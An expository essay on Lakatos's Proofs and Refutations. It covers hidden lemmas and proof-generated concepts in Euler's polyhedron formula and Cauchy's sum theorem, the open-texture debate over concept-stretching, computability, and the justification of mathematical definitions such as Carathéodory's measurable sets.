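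A hidden lemma is one that a proof uses without stating it. Alpha says that leaving such lemmas out is sensible shorthand. Gamma answers that before the cylinder came up as a counterexample, Alpha could not have imagined the lemma to be false, so he can hardly have been abbreviating it. Gamma is right, and the history of Cauchy's proof supports him. In 1869 J. C. Becker pointed out that Cauchy had silently assumed all polyhedra to be simple, and called it an error. Ernst Steinitz later insisted that nobody could have failed to notice that Euler's formula has exceptions. Lakatos regards Steinitz's claim as rewriting history to protect great mathematicians.

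Theta and Kappa think Alpha is now behaving like Delta, who also discovered hidden clauses whenever he was in trouble. The comparison is fair, and the new condition is nearly the same as Delta's sixth definition, that an edge has two vertices. But Delta added his clause only because the cylinder would otherwise be a counterexample to the formula, whereas the class can now point to the step of the proof that needs the vertices.

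Without this link to the proof, the method would be no better than monster-barring. At one point Gamma says that any lemma will do as long as the counterexample violates it. Another pupil, Lambda, replies that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then exclude the cylinder. It would also exclude the cube, which has 12. Lambda wants lemmas that fit "the spirit of the thought-experiment", and Gamma objects that this is psychology. Lambda's phrase is vague, but we can usually replace it with an answerable question, namely which step of the proof fails if the lemma is false.

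The search for hidden lemmas has no guaranteed end. Lambda counts a proof-analysis as rigorous if no case satisfies all its lemmas but breaks the formula, and nobody can rule out finding such a case later. Alpha complains that the theorems will grow longer and clumsier for ever. Mathematicians usually avoid long theorems by moving the conditions into definitions, which then grow longer instead. Lakatos reports that the definition of an ordinary polyhedron in the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* takes up 45 lines.

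### Concepts that come from a proof

"Simple" and "simply connected" are proof-generated concepts, meaning that their definitions state what a proof turned out to need. They restrict "polyhedron", but they also let in objects that nobody would have called polyhedra before Cauchy. Pi gives the example of a globe with a political map on it, which has curved faces and irregular edges. We can still cut out a country, stretch the rest flat, and carry out the whole proof, provided that no country is ring-shaped. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus wrote in 1960 that the formula holds for the countries of the world whatever the political situation. Lakatos objects in a footnote that San Marino lies entirely inside Italy, which makes Italy ring-shaped.

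Cauchy did not see how widely his idea applied. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the proof allows bent faces, but he kept the edges straight. Arthur Cayley, Johann Listing and Camille Jordan separately allowed curved edges in the 1860s. Mathematicians took half a century to ask what the proof required of a solid.

A different proof of the same formula produces a different concept. Gergonne imagined looking into a polyhedron through one transparent face. If he could see all the other faces, he had a flat picture of the network and could continue much as Cauchy did. Lakatos replaces the eye with a camera. Legendre chose a point inside the solid and projected the faces outwards onto a surrounding sphere, which works if their images do not overlap. The pupil Beta concludes that the three proofs yield three theorems, about solids that we can stretch flat, photograph or project. Most nineteenth-century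 mathematicians believed they were proving a single theorem in different ways.

Beta's point is good, but Omega is wrong to say that Legendre's proof covers fewer solids than Gergonne's. The star-shaped solid with 60 triangular faces, which Rho preferred to Gamma's version, is a counterexample. We can see the inside of every face from the solid's centre, so Legendre's proof applies, but we can't see the whole inside from any one face, so Gergonne's doesn't. Cauchy's proof also covers this solid, along with many that are too badly dented for either of the others.

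The Teacher in *Proofs and Refutations* warns that in a mature theory a proof may bring up nothing unexpected, leaving the theorem the same as the original guess. He expects proofs to improve guesses mainly in young, growing theories.

### The loss of content

Omega likes lemma-incorporation but notices that each new condition makes the theorem less open to counterexamples and also makes it apply to fewer of the solids that the class started with. The method can therefore exclude solids for which the theorem holds, as Beta's retreat did.

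Building a proof's conditions into the theorem can, at the extreme, leave the theorem empty. Alpha proposes, as an irrefutable "master-theorem", that the formula holds for all polyhedra on which we can carry out Cauchy's proof. This is hardly more than a tautology, since it does not tell us which polyhedra those are. The Teacher came close to the same thing when he first repaired the step of removing triangles, by saying that we should remove them in such a way that V − E + F does not change. Kappa agreed, sarcastically, that in that case it does not change. "Simple" is a better condition because we can find out whether a solid is simple without first counting its vertices, edges and faces.

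Omega's remedy is to replace a refuted lemma with a better one wherever possible. This may take only a small repair, such as correcting the order in which the triangles are removed. It may also mean abandoning the whole proof for a deeper one that covers more cases, as Cauchy's does compared with Gergonne's. Gergonne himself praised Cauchy's proof for not assuming convexity.

Omega wants a final proof that covers every solid satisfying the formula and no others. He rejects even Cauchy's proof because of another of Kepler's star polyhedra, the great stellated dodecahedron. It has 12 star-shaped faces, 30 edges and 20 vertices, so it satisfies the formula: 20 − 30 + 12 = 2. Cauchy's proof can explain this, although Omega thinks it cannot. If we count each star as a single face, the twelve stars join one another in the same pattern as the faces of an ordinary dodecahedron, so a rubber model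 whose faces could pass through one another would inflate into a ball.

A better example for Omega is the drilled cube, which is the picture frame without its mitre lines. Its tunnel and two ring-shaped faces violate both conditions of the theorem, yet it satisfies the formula. Beta finds it irrational that a solid with one fault should fail the formula when a solid with more faults satisfies it. Adding another condition could not help here, because conditions only exclude solids.

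### A formula for more solids

A pupil named Zeta thinks the class has been asking too narrow a question. It set out to find how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, but focused on V − E + F = 2 only because the first examples happened to satisfy it. He proposes to build solids up and see how V − E + F changes.

He and Sigma start with a single polygon. It has as many vertices as edges, and one face, so its total V − E + F is 1. Attaching a second polygon with n edges along a chain of k edges, which contains k + 1 vertices, adds n − k edges, n − k − 1 vertices and one face. The total therefore changes by (n − k − 1) − (n − k) + 1 = 0, and it remains 1 however many polygons are attached in this way. The last polygon closes the surface and adds only a face, so the total becomes 2. The pupils have thus reached Euler's formula without counting the vertices, edges and faces of any particular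 solid.

Zeta next pastes together two finished solids whose totals add up to 4. If he joins them at one face each, the two faces disappear, and the vertices and edges that merge are equal in number and cancel, which leaves 2. If he instead joins two C-shaped bars at both ends, four faces disappear and the total is 0. The result is a picture frame, which explains the old counterexample. Every further tunnel lowers the total by 2.

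Rho reaches the same result by working backwards. He imagines cutting through one bar of a soft clay frame with a thread. The cut adds two faces and equal numbers of edges and vertices, so the number of vertices minus edges plus faces rises by 2. It also turns the frame into a solid that we could inflate into a ball.

Ring-shaped faces are easy to add. We have seen that a line across a ring adds an edge but no face, so rubbing such a line out raises the total by 1. For a solid with a single connected surface, this gives

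V − E + F = 2 − 2t + r,

where t is the number of tunnels and r is the number of holes in faces. A solid with a cavity has more than one surface, and we add up the results for each.

| Solid | t | r | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Crested cube | 0 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Picture frame with mitre lines | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Drilled cube | 1 | 2 | 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

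The drilled cube is no longer a mystery. Its tunnel takes away 2 and its two ring-shaped faces put 2 back.

Lhuilier had guessed nearly the same formula in 1812–13 from his list of exceptions, but he could not prove the part about tunnels. In 1861 Listing pointed out that "tunnel" is not clear enough. If a passage inside a solid branches and comes out in three places, it is hard to say how many tunnels there are. Mathematicians replaced the word with a count of the cuts that we can make before the solid falls apart, the same cuts that Rho makes in his clay. Under this definition, the branching passage counts as two ordinary tunnels. Lakatos stresses that the definition came out of attempts to prove and refute Lhuilier's formula, not from reflecting on what "tunnel" really means.

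The general formula has limits too. Zeta traces his construction back to a single vertex, so it can never produce the cylinder, which has no vertices. Gamma also doubts that all the extra generality is worth having. He is happy to learn about tunnels but regards the terms for ring-shaped faces and cavities as bookkeeping. Becker's experience supports Gamma's doubt. After years of work, Becker published a general formula that he said brought the subject to a conclusion, then learned that Lhuilier had known all of it more than fifty years earlier.

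Replacing a bad lemma or finding a deeper theorem takes a new idea, which the rules do not supply, so Lakatos words them as advice to "try". The method gives much more definite guidance on where to look for a missing condition than on how to recover the cases that the condition excludes.

### Cauchy's theorem on continuous functions

The book's other main case comes from analysis, the theory behind calculus. It is a stronger test because nobody can settle it by looking at solids. A series is a sum of infinitely many terms, each of which is here a function of x. The series converges at x if the sum of its first n terms approaches a definite value as n grows. In his 1821 textbook, Cauchy claimed that if all the terms are continuous and the series converges, its sum is also continuous.

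Write sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms and s(x) for the whole sum. We need to show that s(x + h) is close to s(x) when h is small. As nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, sets it out, Cauchy's argument splits the difference into three parts:

s(x + h) − s(x) = [s(x + h) − sₙ(x + h)] + [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + [sₙ(x) − s(x)].

The first and last brackets are small if n is large, because the series converges. The middle bracket is small if h is small, because sₙ is continuous, being a sum of finitely many continuous functions. So it seems that the whole difference must be small.

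A simple counterexample is the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …, for x from 0 to 1. Its terms are all continuous, and its first n terms add up to xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ approaches 0 if x is less than 1, but stays at 1 if x is 1. The sum of the series is therefore 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.

The series converges at every point, but it does so more and more slowly as x gets close to 1.

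| x | Smallest n for which xⁿ is below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 |

Cauchy's argument fails because no single n is large enough for every x below 1. If we start at x = 1 and move a small distance d to the left, the first bracket has size (1 − d)ⁿ, the middle one has size 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, and the last is 0, so the sizes always add up to 1. Making n larger shrinks the first bracket but enlarges the middle one, and making d smaller does the reverse.

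The historical counterexamples were series of sines and cosines, of the kind that Joseph Fourier had used to study heat. In 1826 Abel pointed out that sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … is a counterexample to Cauchy's theorem, because its sum is x/2 between −π and π but jumps at π. He therefore restricted himself to power series, whose terms are constant multiples of 1, x, x² and so on, and proved the result he needed for those.

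Abel's restriction was safe but much too narrow. The series cos x + ¼ cos 2x + ⅑ cos 3x + … has a continuous sum, but its graph has a sharp corner at x = 0, which no power series can produce there. The restriction also left the original mistake unexplained. Lakatos says it never occurred to Cauchy or Abel that an exception was a reason to look at the proof again.

Philipp Ludwig Seidel did look again, in 1847. He reasoned that since the theorem has exceptions, its proof must rest on a hidden assumption, and that a closer analysis ought to reveal it. He found that near a jump the series must converge arbitrarily slowly, as xⁿ does near 1. The condition that rules this out is uniform convergence. The two definitions differ only in what the choice of N may depend on:

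- A series converges on an interval if, for every x in the interval and every margin of error ε > 0, there is an N such that sₙ(x) is within ε of s(x) for all n ≥ N.
- It converges uniformly if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that sₙ(x) is within ε of s(x) for all n ≥ N and every x in the interval.

The proof works if the series converges uniformly. We can then choose n so that the first and last brackets are each smaller than ε/3 for every h. With that n fixed, we can choose h small enough to bring the middle bracket below ε/3, so the total is below ε. The corrected theorem is that a uniformly convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum.

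Lakatos credits Seidel with first stating the rule that a counterexample should send us back to the proof to look for a hidden lemma. In an appendix to the book, reissued as *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), he dates the discovery of the whole method to the 1840s. He treats uniform convergence as a proof-generated concept, along with later examples such as Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set. The case fits his account very well, because uniform convergence is exactly what the three brackets require, and it is hard to see why anyone would single it out just by looking at examples of series.

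The new condition excludes some cases in which the theorem's conclusion holds, just as "simple" excludes the drilled cube. The functions xⁿ − x²ⁿ converge to 0 at every point from 0 to 1, so their limit is continuous. But each function reaches ¼ at the point where xⁿ = ½, so the convergence is not uniform.

George Stokes published a similar idea in the same year as Seidel, and Karl Weierstrass had already used uniform convergence in a manuscript of 1841, so mathematicians could reach the concept without looking for the flaw in Cauchy's proof. Worrall and Zahar say in their preface to Lakatos's book that he thought his material on Cauchy and Fourier needed more historical research.

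Historians still disagree about what Cauchy meant in 1821. He reasoned with infinitely small quantities, and on one reading he required the series to converge even at points infinitely close to x. The series for xⁿ fails that test near 1, and Fourier's series fail it near their jumps. Lakatos later favoured this reading. If it is right, Seidel's concept is just as useful, but the famous counterexamples never contradicted the theorem Cauchy had in mind.

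## Whether a counterexample refutes a claim or changes its meaning

Near the end of the dialogue, a pupil called Pi argues that the class has misjudged Delta, who kept adding clauses to the definition of "polyhedron". The others thought he was shrinking the concept to keep counterexamples out. Pi says that Delta kept the concept as he had found it, while Alpha and Gamma were concept-stretching, which means widening a term to cover new cases. If Pi is right, the picture frame refuted a claim that nobody had made before, rather than exposing a mistake of Euler's.

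### Pi's argument

We can set the argument out in four premises.

1. When Euler announced his formula, people used "polyhedron" for convex solids and some dented ones. The word did not cover the picture frame.
2. So "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" and "the picture frame does not satisfy it" were consistent, and both were true.
3. The two statements conflict only once someone stretches "polyhedron" to cover the frame.
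4. The counterexamples that matter to the growth of mathematics are all like this one.

Pi concludes that interesting refutations and changes of language always occur together. He says the mathematician has to choose between languages. In the old language the frame is not a polyhedron, so there is nothing to explain, but in a language stretched to count it as one, Euler's claim is false. Another pupil, Zeta, adds that mathematicians can then explain the frame in a third language, which here has a term for tunnels. Pi thinks logic studies a fixed language, while heuristic studies how mathematicians move from one language to the next.

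Pi blames Delta's troubles on the first definition, which covers more solids than Legendre meant it to. If Legendre had defined the narrow meaning instead, Gamma would have had to write the new definitions. He might have introduced "complex polyhedra", built by soldering ordinary ones together at matching faces, and his definitions would have grown longer with each new monster. Pi's point is a good one, because the person who has to keep adding clauses is not necessarily the one who is changing the meaning.

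Gamma is persuaded and says that all six of Delta's definitions stood for the same inherited concept. That cannot be quite right, because the crested cube, which has a ring-shaped face, satisfies all six, and by Pi's own account the original concept excluded such solids.

### What "polyhedron" meant in 1750

The evidence for Pi's first premise is mostly that earlier geometers did not mention certain solids, which does not show that they excluded them. Lakatos says that the first dented polyhedron in any geometry text is a figure in Euler's paper of 1750, and that nobody before Lhuilier mentioned dented solids of the kind for which Cauchy's first step fails. Similarly, Europeans who had seen only white swans did not mean "white" by "swan", and when they met black ones in Australia they called them swans. Frames were familiar objects in 1750, but geometers had apparently never asked whether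 a frame was a polyhedron.

One could hold instead that the first users had a wide concept and a false belief about it. The editorial summary of Euler's paper describes bodies enclosed by plane faces, and a picture frame is such a body. Lhuilier also presented his hollow crystals as exceptions to Euler's theorem, not as a proposal about what a word means. Pi answers that concept-stretching usually goes unnoticed because everyone's usage widens together. But then he cannot appeal to what mathematicians thought they were doing either, which weakens his case for the narrow concept.

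The wide account also has a difficulty, because "solid with flat faces" leaves many cases undecided. It does not settle whether two tetrahedra that share an edge are one solid or two, or whether a five-pointed star is a single face. On a third account, there was no fact about what the word "polyhedron" meant in such cases.

| What the first users had | Euler's claim, as first meant | What happened when the frame came up |
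|---|---|---|
| A narrow concept that excluded the frame | True | People changed the meaning of "polyhedron" |
| A wide concept that included the frame | False | People found a plain counterexample |
| A concept with no settled answer for the frame | Not yet definite enough to be true or false of every solid | People had to decide whether the word applied |

### Open texture

The third account comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. A word has open texture if a case could arise in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Suppose an animal just like a cat grows to a gigantic size. *Open Texture and Analyticity* quotes Waismann's question of whether this is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Nothing that English speakers have said or done about cats settles the question. As Margalit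 explains the reasoning in *Open Texture*, we cannot foresee every situation in which we might want to use a word, so no set of rules can cover them all.

Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Bald" is vague because heads range smoothly from hairy to hairless, with no obvious place to draw the line. Cases of open texture usually arise unexpectedly. "Mother" seemed definite until it became possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

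Waismann thought mathematical concepts could be completely defined, because once we have given the three sides of a triangle there is nothing left to add. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, replies that this holds for triangles in Euclid's geometry, but that in a space of varying curvature it may be unclear what counts as a straight side. His main historical example is "polyhedron". Euclid defined a solid as something with length, breadth and depth, but never used the definition. Mathematicians proved theorems about polyhedra for two thousand years without needing to know whether a picture frame was one.

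Shapiro's account fits the frame and the joined tetrahedra better than either of the others, but it does not fit the cylinder, which has a curved side. Flat faces were part of what everyone had meant by "polyhedron," so Gamma was stretching the word when he offered the cylinder as a counterexample.

If Shapiro is right about the frame, Pi's first premise is false, because the word "polyhedron" did not exclude the frame any more than it included it. The second premise then fails too, since "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" had no settled truth value for frames. Something close to the third premise survives, namely that there was no contradiction until someone decided how to use the word. But Delta and Gamma each made its unsettled meaning more definite, in opposite directions, rather than preserving it. Mathematicians did discover, rather than decide, that the frame's total is 0 and that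 it cannot be stretched flat, and both facts hold whatever we call it.

### A worked example: computability

Shapiro's other main example is computability. People already knew roughly what it meant to calculate something by following rules, but in the 1930s Alan Turing and others proposed exact definitions. Turing's definition used an idealised machine with unlimited time and memory.

One unsettled question was whether a function counts as computable if calculating its values is impracticable. The Ackermann function takes two whole numbers and produces a third by simple rules. In its usual version, its value is 29 at (3, 2) and 65,533 at (4, 1), but at (4, 2) it has 19,729 digits. Shapiro notes that a computation at (5, 5) would need more particles than there are in the universe. The function is computable under Turing's definition, but in the early debates some prominent mathematicians denied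 that such functions were computable, and it is hard to say that they misunderstood the word.

Partial functions, which have no value for some inputs, are a clearer example. If we number all computer programs, we can define h(n) to be 1 if program n stops when run on the number n, and to have no value if it runs forever. Whether h is computable depends on what we require of an algorithm for a partial function.

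- By the definition now in use, the algorithm must give the right value where there is one, and must give no output where there is none. It may simply run for ever. Then h is computable: run program n on n, and print 1 if it stops.
- Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley, whom Shapiro discusses, argue that the algorithm must also register that a value is missing. Then h is not computable, because such an algorithm would tell us which programs stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

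Shapiro thinks nothing in the usage of the early 1930s decided between these requirements. The current definition became standard because it proved fruitful. Suppose an algorithm lists computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each with a value for every input. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is also computable, but it can't be on the list because it differs from each fₙ at n. So no such list can be complete. If we allow partial functions, we can have a complete list. It then includes g, say as fₖ, and the only consequence is that fₖ has no value at k. Much of the theory of computation rests on these complete lists.

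Some would dispute that the old notion was so unsettled. Church's thesis is that a function on the whole numbers is computable in the intuitive sense exactly when it meets the formal definitions. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing analysed the intuitive concept. Turing's machines work on symbols, so we have to say which symbols stand for which numbers, and Rescorla argues that this makes the supposed analysis circular. If Church's thesis is true, the intuitive notion must have had definite boundaries, at least for functions with a value for every input. The disagreement over h could still reflect a genuine gap in the notion.

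Did "computable" mean the same before and after it was formally defined? Waismann had asked this about "time", a word people used long before they could measure time reliably, and decided that the question relied on "too blurred an expression". Shapiro agrees. For the same reason, we do not have to choose between two views in the dialogue of what Cauchy's proof did to "polyhedron": Beta calls the result an improved concept, and Theta calls it a totally different one. For the new concept to count as an improvement, it is enough that cubes and pyramids fall under both it and the old one, and that the later theorem implies Euler's formula for them.

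Sometimes the principles we use to define a concept conflict in new cases. Euclid held that a part is always smaller than the whole. It also seems obvious that two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members. The two principles agree for finite collections but conflict for infinite ones. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet we can pair every whole number with its double. Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle and gave up Euclid's. Shapiro points out that this was not the only option, since Paolo Mancosu showed in 2009 how to develop a consistent, though less elegant, theory that keeps Euclid's principle. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that the even numbers refuted Euclid.

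### Logical and heuristic counterexamples

Pi's fourth premise, that all the important counterexamples involve stretching, builds on Theta's distinction between logical and heuristic counterexamples. A logical counterexample shows that a theorem is false. The cylinder was one, because it met every condition the class had listed but did not satisfy the formula. A heuristic counterexample leaves the theorem true but shows that it covers too little. For example, the theorem about simple polyhedra does not cover picture frames, and Theta thinks this should bother us as much as a falsehood would.

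Pi goes further and says that even the logical counterexamples were heuristic, since they too depended on a change of language. Beta explains why the class should still welcome them. If someone with the narrow concept of a polyhedron discovered Cauchy's proof, every step would work on every polyhedron he could think of, so he would never turn the lemmas into conditions or learn what the proof depends on. Lakatos thinks Cauchy himself was in this position. Cauchy wrote that his formula for networks held whether the polygons lay in one plane or several, because only their number mattered, which was true of the surfaces he had in mind but not of a picture frame.

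Alpha objects that Theta and Pi are stretching the word "counterexample" to support their theory that knowledge grows through criticism. He has a point, because a theorem that does not mention frames does not conflict with them, and most heuristic counterexamples could more plainly be called "unanswered questions."

The premise is also false as a general claim about mathematics. Pierre de Fermat believed that all numbers of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 are prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are prime, but Euler found that the next, 4,294,967,297, is 641 times 6,700,417. This refuted Fermat's claim without anyone stretching the concept of "prime" or "number". Gamma says in the dialogue that correcting a silly mistake does not deserve to count as a refutation, but Fermat's belief was not a silly mistake. If Pi dismissed the case as uninteresting because no concept changed, he would be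 protecting his own claim as Delta protected Euler's claim about polyhedra.

Concepts can also change without a refutation. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, gives the example of points at infinity, which geometers added to make parallel lines meet rather than to answer a counterexample. Corfield, in *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process*, similarly credits Lakatos with explaining how definitions get modified, but finds more fundamental kinds of development missing. Pi describes one important link between refutation and conceptual change, but each can also happen in other ways.

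### Whether stretching could refute anything

Kappa bases his scepticism on Pi's argument. He says we can read the terms of any statement narrowly enough to make it true, or widely enough to make it false. If we accept wide readings, we will refute every theorem in turn, but if we refuse them, we will need ever more definitions, because someone can stretch the words in each new one.

Gamma challenges Kappa to refute the theorem about simple polyhedra. Kappa takes the two tetrahedra that share an edge and claims they are simple, because after removing a face he can open up the second tetrahedron along the shared edge and lay everything flat. Gamma protests that this splits the edge in two, and that stretching must match the points of the two surfaces one to one. Kappa says he doesn't care for such a narrow idea of stretching. Gamma then falls back on 2 + 2 = 4. Kappa replies that two two-pound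 items packed in a one-pound box make a five-pound parcel. He suggests correcting the theorem to say that 2 + 2 = 4 for "weightless" addition.

Pi had already offered a partial defence. He distrusts counterexamples made by arbitrarily widening a word, and calls them freaks. He prefers those that come from extending a proof, because they come with an explanation. When Zeta pasted two C-shaped bars together to make a picture frame, the construction also explained why its total was 0. But Theta warns against dismissing freaks, since they may make a new theory necessary. In 1861 Cayley and Listing both allowed edges without vertices, as on the cylinder, and saw that these would require a new theory.

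Currie, in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, doubts that any general rule separates useful concept-stretching from the merely annoying kind. Someone could insist on treating continuous functions as polyhedra and demand to know how many edges they have. Currie's best suggestion is that good stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, and he admits that this is hardly satisfactory. It does at least explain what is wrong with the parcel example, since Kappa has not discovered anything about addition and no mathematician would learn anything from adding "weightless" to the theorem.

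Feferman replies to the sceptic that some concepts, such as the positive integers, are already clear enough. Mathematicians have stretched "number" many times, to include fractions, negative numbers and more, but Feferman says that in the whole history of number theory, criticism of proofs has never involved criticism of the basic concepts about the positive integers. He suspects that Lakatos leaves out number theory because it threatens his view. That suspicion may be unfair, but the example is strong. Open texture seems to be common in mathematics but not universal.

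Theta's answer to Kappa draws on Bernard Bolzano, an early nineteenth-century philosopher and mathematician. A statement is logically true with respect to some of its terms if no reinterpretation of those terms makes it false. An example is "if all simple solids satisfy the formula, and the frame does not, then the frame is not simple". This remains true whatever we mean by "simple", "frame" and "the formula", as long as "if", "all" and "not" keep their meanings.

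Kappa's tetrahedra show how this helps. Removing a face leaves 7 of the pair's 8 faces, and splitting the shared edge turns 11 edges into 12, so the flat network has V − E + F = 6 − 12 + 7 = 1, as Cauchy's proof requires. But Kappa's "stretching" added an edge, and the proof assumes that stretching leaves the numbers of vertices, edges and faces unchanged. By reinterpreting the word, he has made a premise false rather than found a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

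Theta must still say which words may not be reinterpreted. Lakatos reports in a footnote that by the 1930s logicians had largely agreed on a short list, though Alfred Tarski, who used it to define logical truth, wondered whether the boundary was arbitrary. Kappa asks whether Theta's theory of rational criticism is also open to stretching, and gets no answer. When Beta says that mathematicians will never accept radical reinterpretation, the Teacher replies that they did accept it, and that this transformed their standards of proof. Geometers now routinely use Kappa's kind of reinterpretation to test inferences. By reinterpreting "straight line" so that Euclid's axiom about parallels is false and his other axioms are true, they show that it does not follow from the others.

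### Whether rigorous proof ends the process

Lakatos's editors, Worrall and Zahar, thought that stretching a concept such as "polyhedron" cannot invalidate a fully rigorous proof, because the conclusion follows however we interpret the descriptive terms. They therefore denied that such proofs are fallible in any serious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees but adds that this is only because we have decided not to stretch the logical words, and that a proof in classical logic may be invalid in another logic.

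A standard example is the proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. Either c is rational, and we have our example, or it is irrational, and then c raised to the power √2 is 2, which is rational. An intuitionist rejects this proof because it assumes that c is either rational or irrational without showing which. But he means something different by "or", and has not found a mistake in the proof as classical reasoning. So the editors are right about validity, and the encyclopedia is right that we still have to choose a logic.

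Currie thinks the editors' point is correct but misses Lakatos's main concern. Heuristic counterexamples showed that a theorem left out solids people wanted to understand, not that its proof was invalid. Making the proof more rigorous does not fix that omission.

Rigour also raises the question of whether translating a claim into formal terms preserves its meaning. In the book's second chapter, a pupil tries to stop the stretching of concepts by restating Euler's formula in vector algebra, whose terms are supposed to be perfectly known. The resulting proof, due to Poincaré, covers ordinary polyhedra, star polyhedra and even the cylinder. The class then asks whether the algebra is still about polyhedra. Lakatos later proposed that an informal theorem can refute a formal theory that contradicts it, though he recognised that not every such contradiction does, because the informal theory may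 be the one at fault.

Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, argue that mathematics resists open texture because proof and rigour are so important to it. This seems right, and it explains why the argument over "polyhedron" died down while people can still argue about whether a giant cat is a cat. A mathematician writing about picture frames today can state exactly which definition of "polyhedron" is in use, and anyone who prefers another can prove a different theorem.

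## What makes one definition better than another

Mathematicians who are free to define "polyhedron" as they like still need a reason to prefer one definition to another. Lakatos thought a good definition lets us prove something worth proving, even if it looks unnatural or departs from what people had meant by the word. His clearest example comes from measure theory, which extends the ideas of length, area and volume to very irregular sets.

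### Carathéodory's measurable sets

To measure a set of points on a line, we can cover it with intervals and add up their lengths. Some coverings are wasteful, so we take the lowest total that coverings can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. This is the set's outer measure, written μ*. It gives the right answer for ordinary sets, but under the usual axioms of set theory we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into two sets so thoroughly interleaved that each has outer measure 1, which makes the parts add up to 2 although the whole measures 1.

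We therefore need to exclude the troublesome sets. Carathéodory's definition of 1914 counts a set E as measurable if, for every set A,

μ*(A) = μ*(A ∩ E) + μ*(A \ E).

Here A ∩ E is the part of A inside E, and A \ E is the part outside. So E must cut every set A into two pieces whose outer measures add up to the outer measure of A, even if A is one of the troublesome sets. It is hard to see why anyone would require this. In *A Meditation on the Carathéodory Criterion* (2021), an online note, the writer begins by admitting that the definition took unusually long to understand.

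The reason is in the proof of the extension theorem, which extends a measure on simple sets, such as intervals, to a very large family of sets on which sizes still add up. If E is measurable and F does not overlap it, taking A to be their union in the definition immediately shows that their sizes add up. We must also show that if E and F are measurable, so is their union. We cut any set A with E, and then cut the remainder, A \ E, with F. That remainder could be almost anything, so it helps a great deal that the definition covers every A.

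The mathematician Paul Halmos wrote in 1950 that a seemingly complicated concept was best justified by its complete success in proving a theorem. Lakatos agreed, and called it uninteresting whether the concept is intuitive, because "its rationale lies not in its intuitiveness but in its proof-ancestor". Werndl discusses this passage in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2009).

He overstates the case a little. Henri Lebesgue had earlier used a more intuitive test, under which a set E between 0 and 1 is measurable if the outer measures of E and of the rest of the interval add up to 1. Carathéodory's test picks out exactly the same sets there. It also makes the proof easier and works where the whole space is infinitely large and Lebesgue's sum would be uninformative. Those are good reasons to prefer it, but part of its appeal is surely that it agrees with a definition people already understood.

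### Werndl's three further grounds

Lakatos never says exactly what makes a definition proof-generated. Mathematicians eventually use every worthwhile definition in some proof, so he must have meant something narrower. Werndl takes him to mean a definition that mathematicians need in order to prove a specific conjecture they consider valuable. She agrees that this is a good reason for a definition, but not that it is the only one.

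Her evidence comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems that follow fixed rules behave in the long run. It grew out of Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases, and one of its main questions is how a system with no chance in its rules can behave randomly. In a standard example, a baker stretches a square sheet of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, puts the right half on top of the left, and repeats. Suppose we drop a speck of flour on the dough at random and note before each round whether it is in the left or right half. The rule leaves nothing to chance, but our notes will look like a record of fair coin tosses, and the earlier ones will not help us predict the next.

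Werndl examined the main definitions of randomness in this field and how mathematicians justified them, both initially and in later textbooks. She found three kinds of justification besides the one Lakatos described.

A definition has natural-world justification if it captures an informal idea that is valuable for describing or understanding the natural world. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai, for example, wanted to measure how random a system is. We can divide the system's possible states into a finite number of boxes, record which box the system is in at each step, and calculate the average information each new record adds in the long run. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the highest average we can reach or approach by changing how we choose the boxes. For the dough it is 1 bit per step, the same as for a fair coin. Dividing the dough into four vertical strips gives 2 bits on the first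 record, but each later record adds only 1. A clock hand that turns by the same angle at every step has an entropy of 0.

Condition-justification means that a definition is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians had already stated and thought valuable. Weak mixing is her main example. A system is ergodic if we cannot split its states into two parts of positive size such that it always stays in the part where it began. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf asked under what condition two copies of a system, running side by side, are ergodic as a pair. It is not enough for the system itself to be ergodic. A clock hand that turns by an irrational fraction of a circle at each step is ergodic, but two such hands always keep the same angle between them, so pairs that start close together stay close together.

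The property Hopf needed was weak mixing. Write μ(A) for the share of all states that lie in a region A, and TⁿA for the region that the contents of A occupy after n steps. A system is weakly mixing if, for any regions A and B,

μ(TⁿA ∩ B) approaches μ(A)μ(B) as n grows,

ignoring some exceptional times that make up a vanishing fraction of the total. In the dough, one kneading turns the left half into the bottom half. A quarter of the dough is then both in that bottom half and on the left, and ½ × ½ = ¼. With the clock hand, the overlap between a half-circle and its rotated copy keeps swinging between nothing and the whole half-circle.

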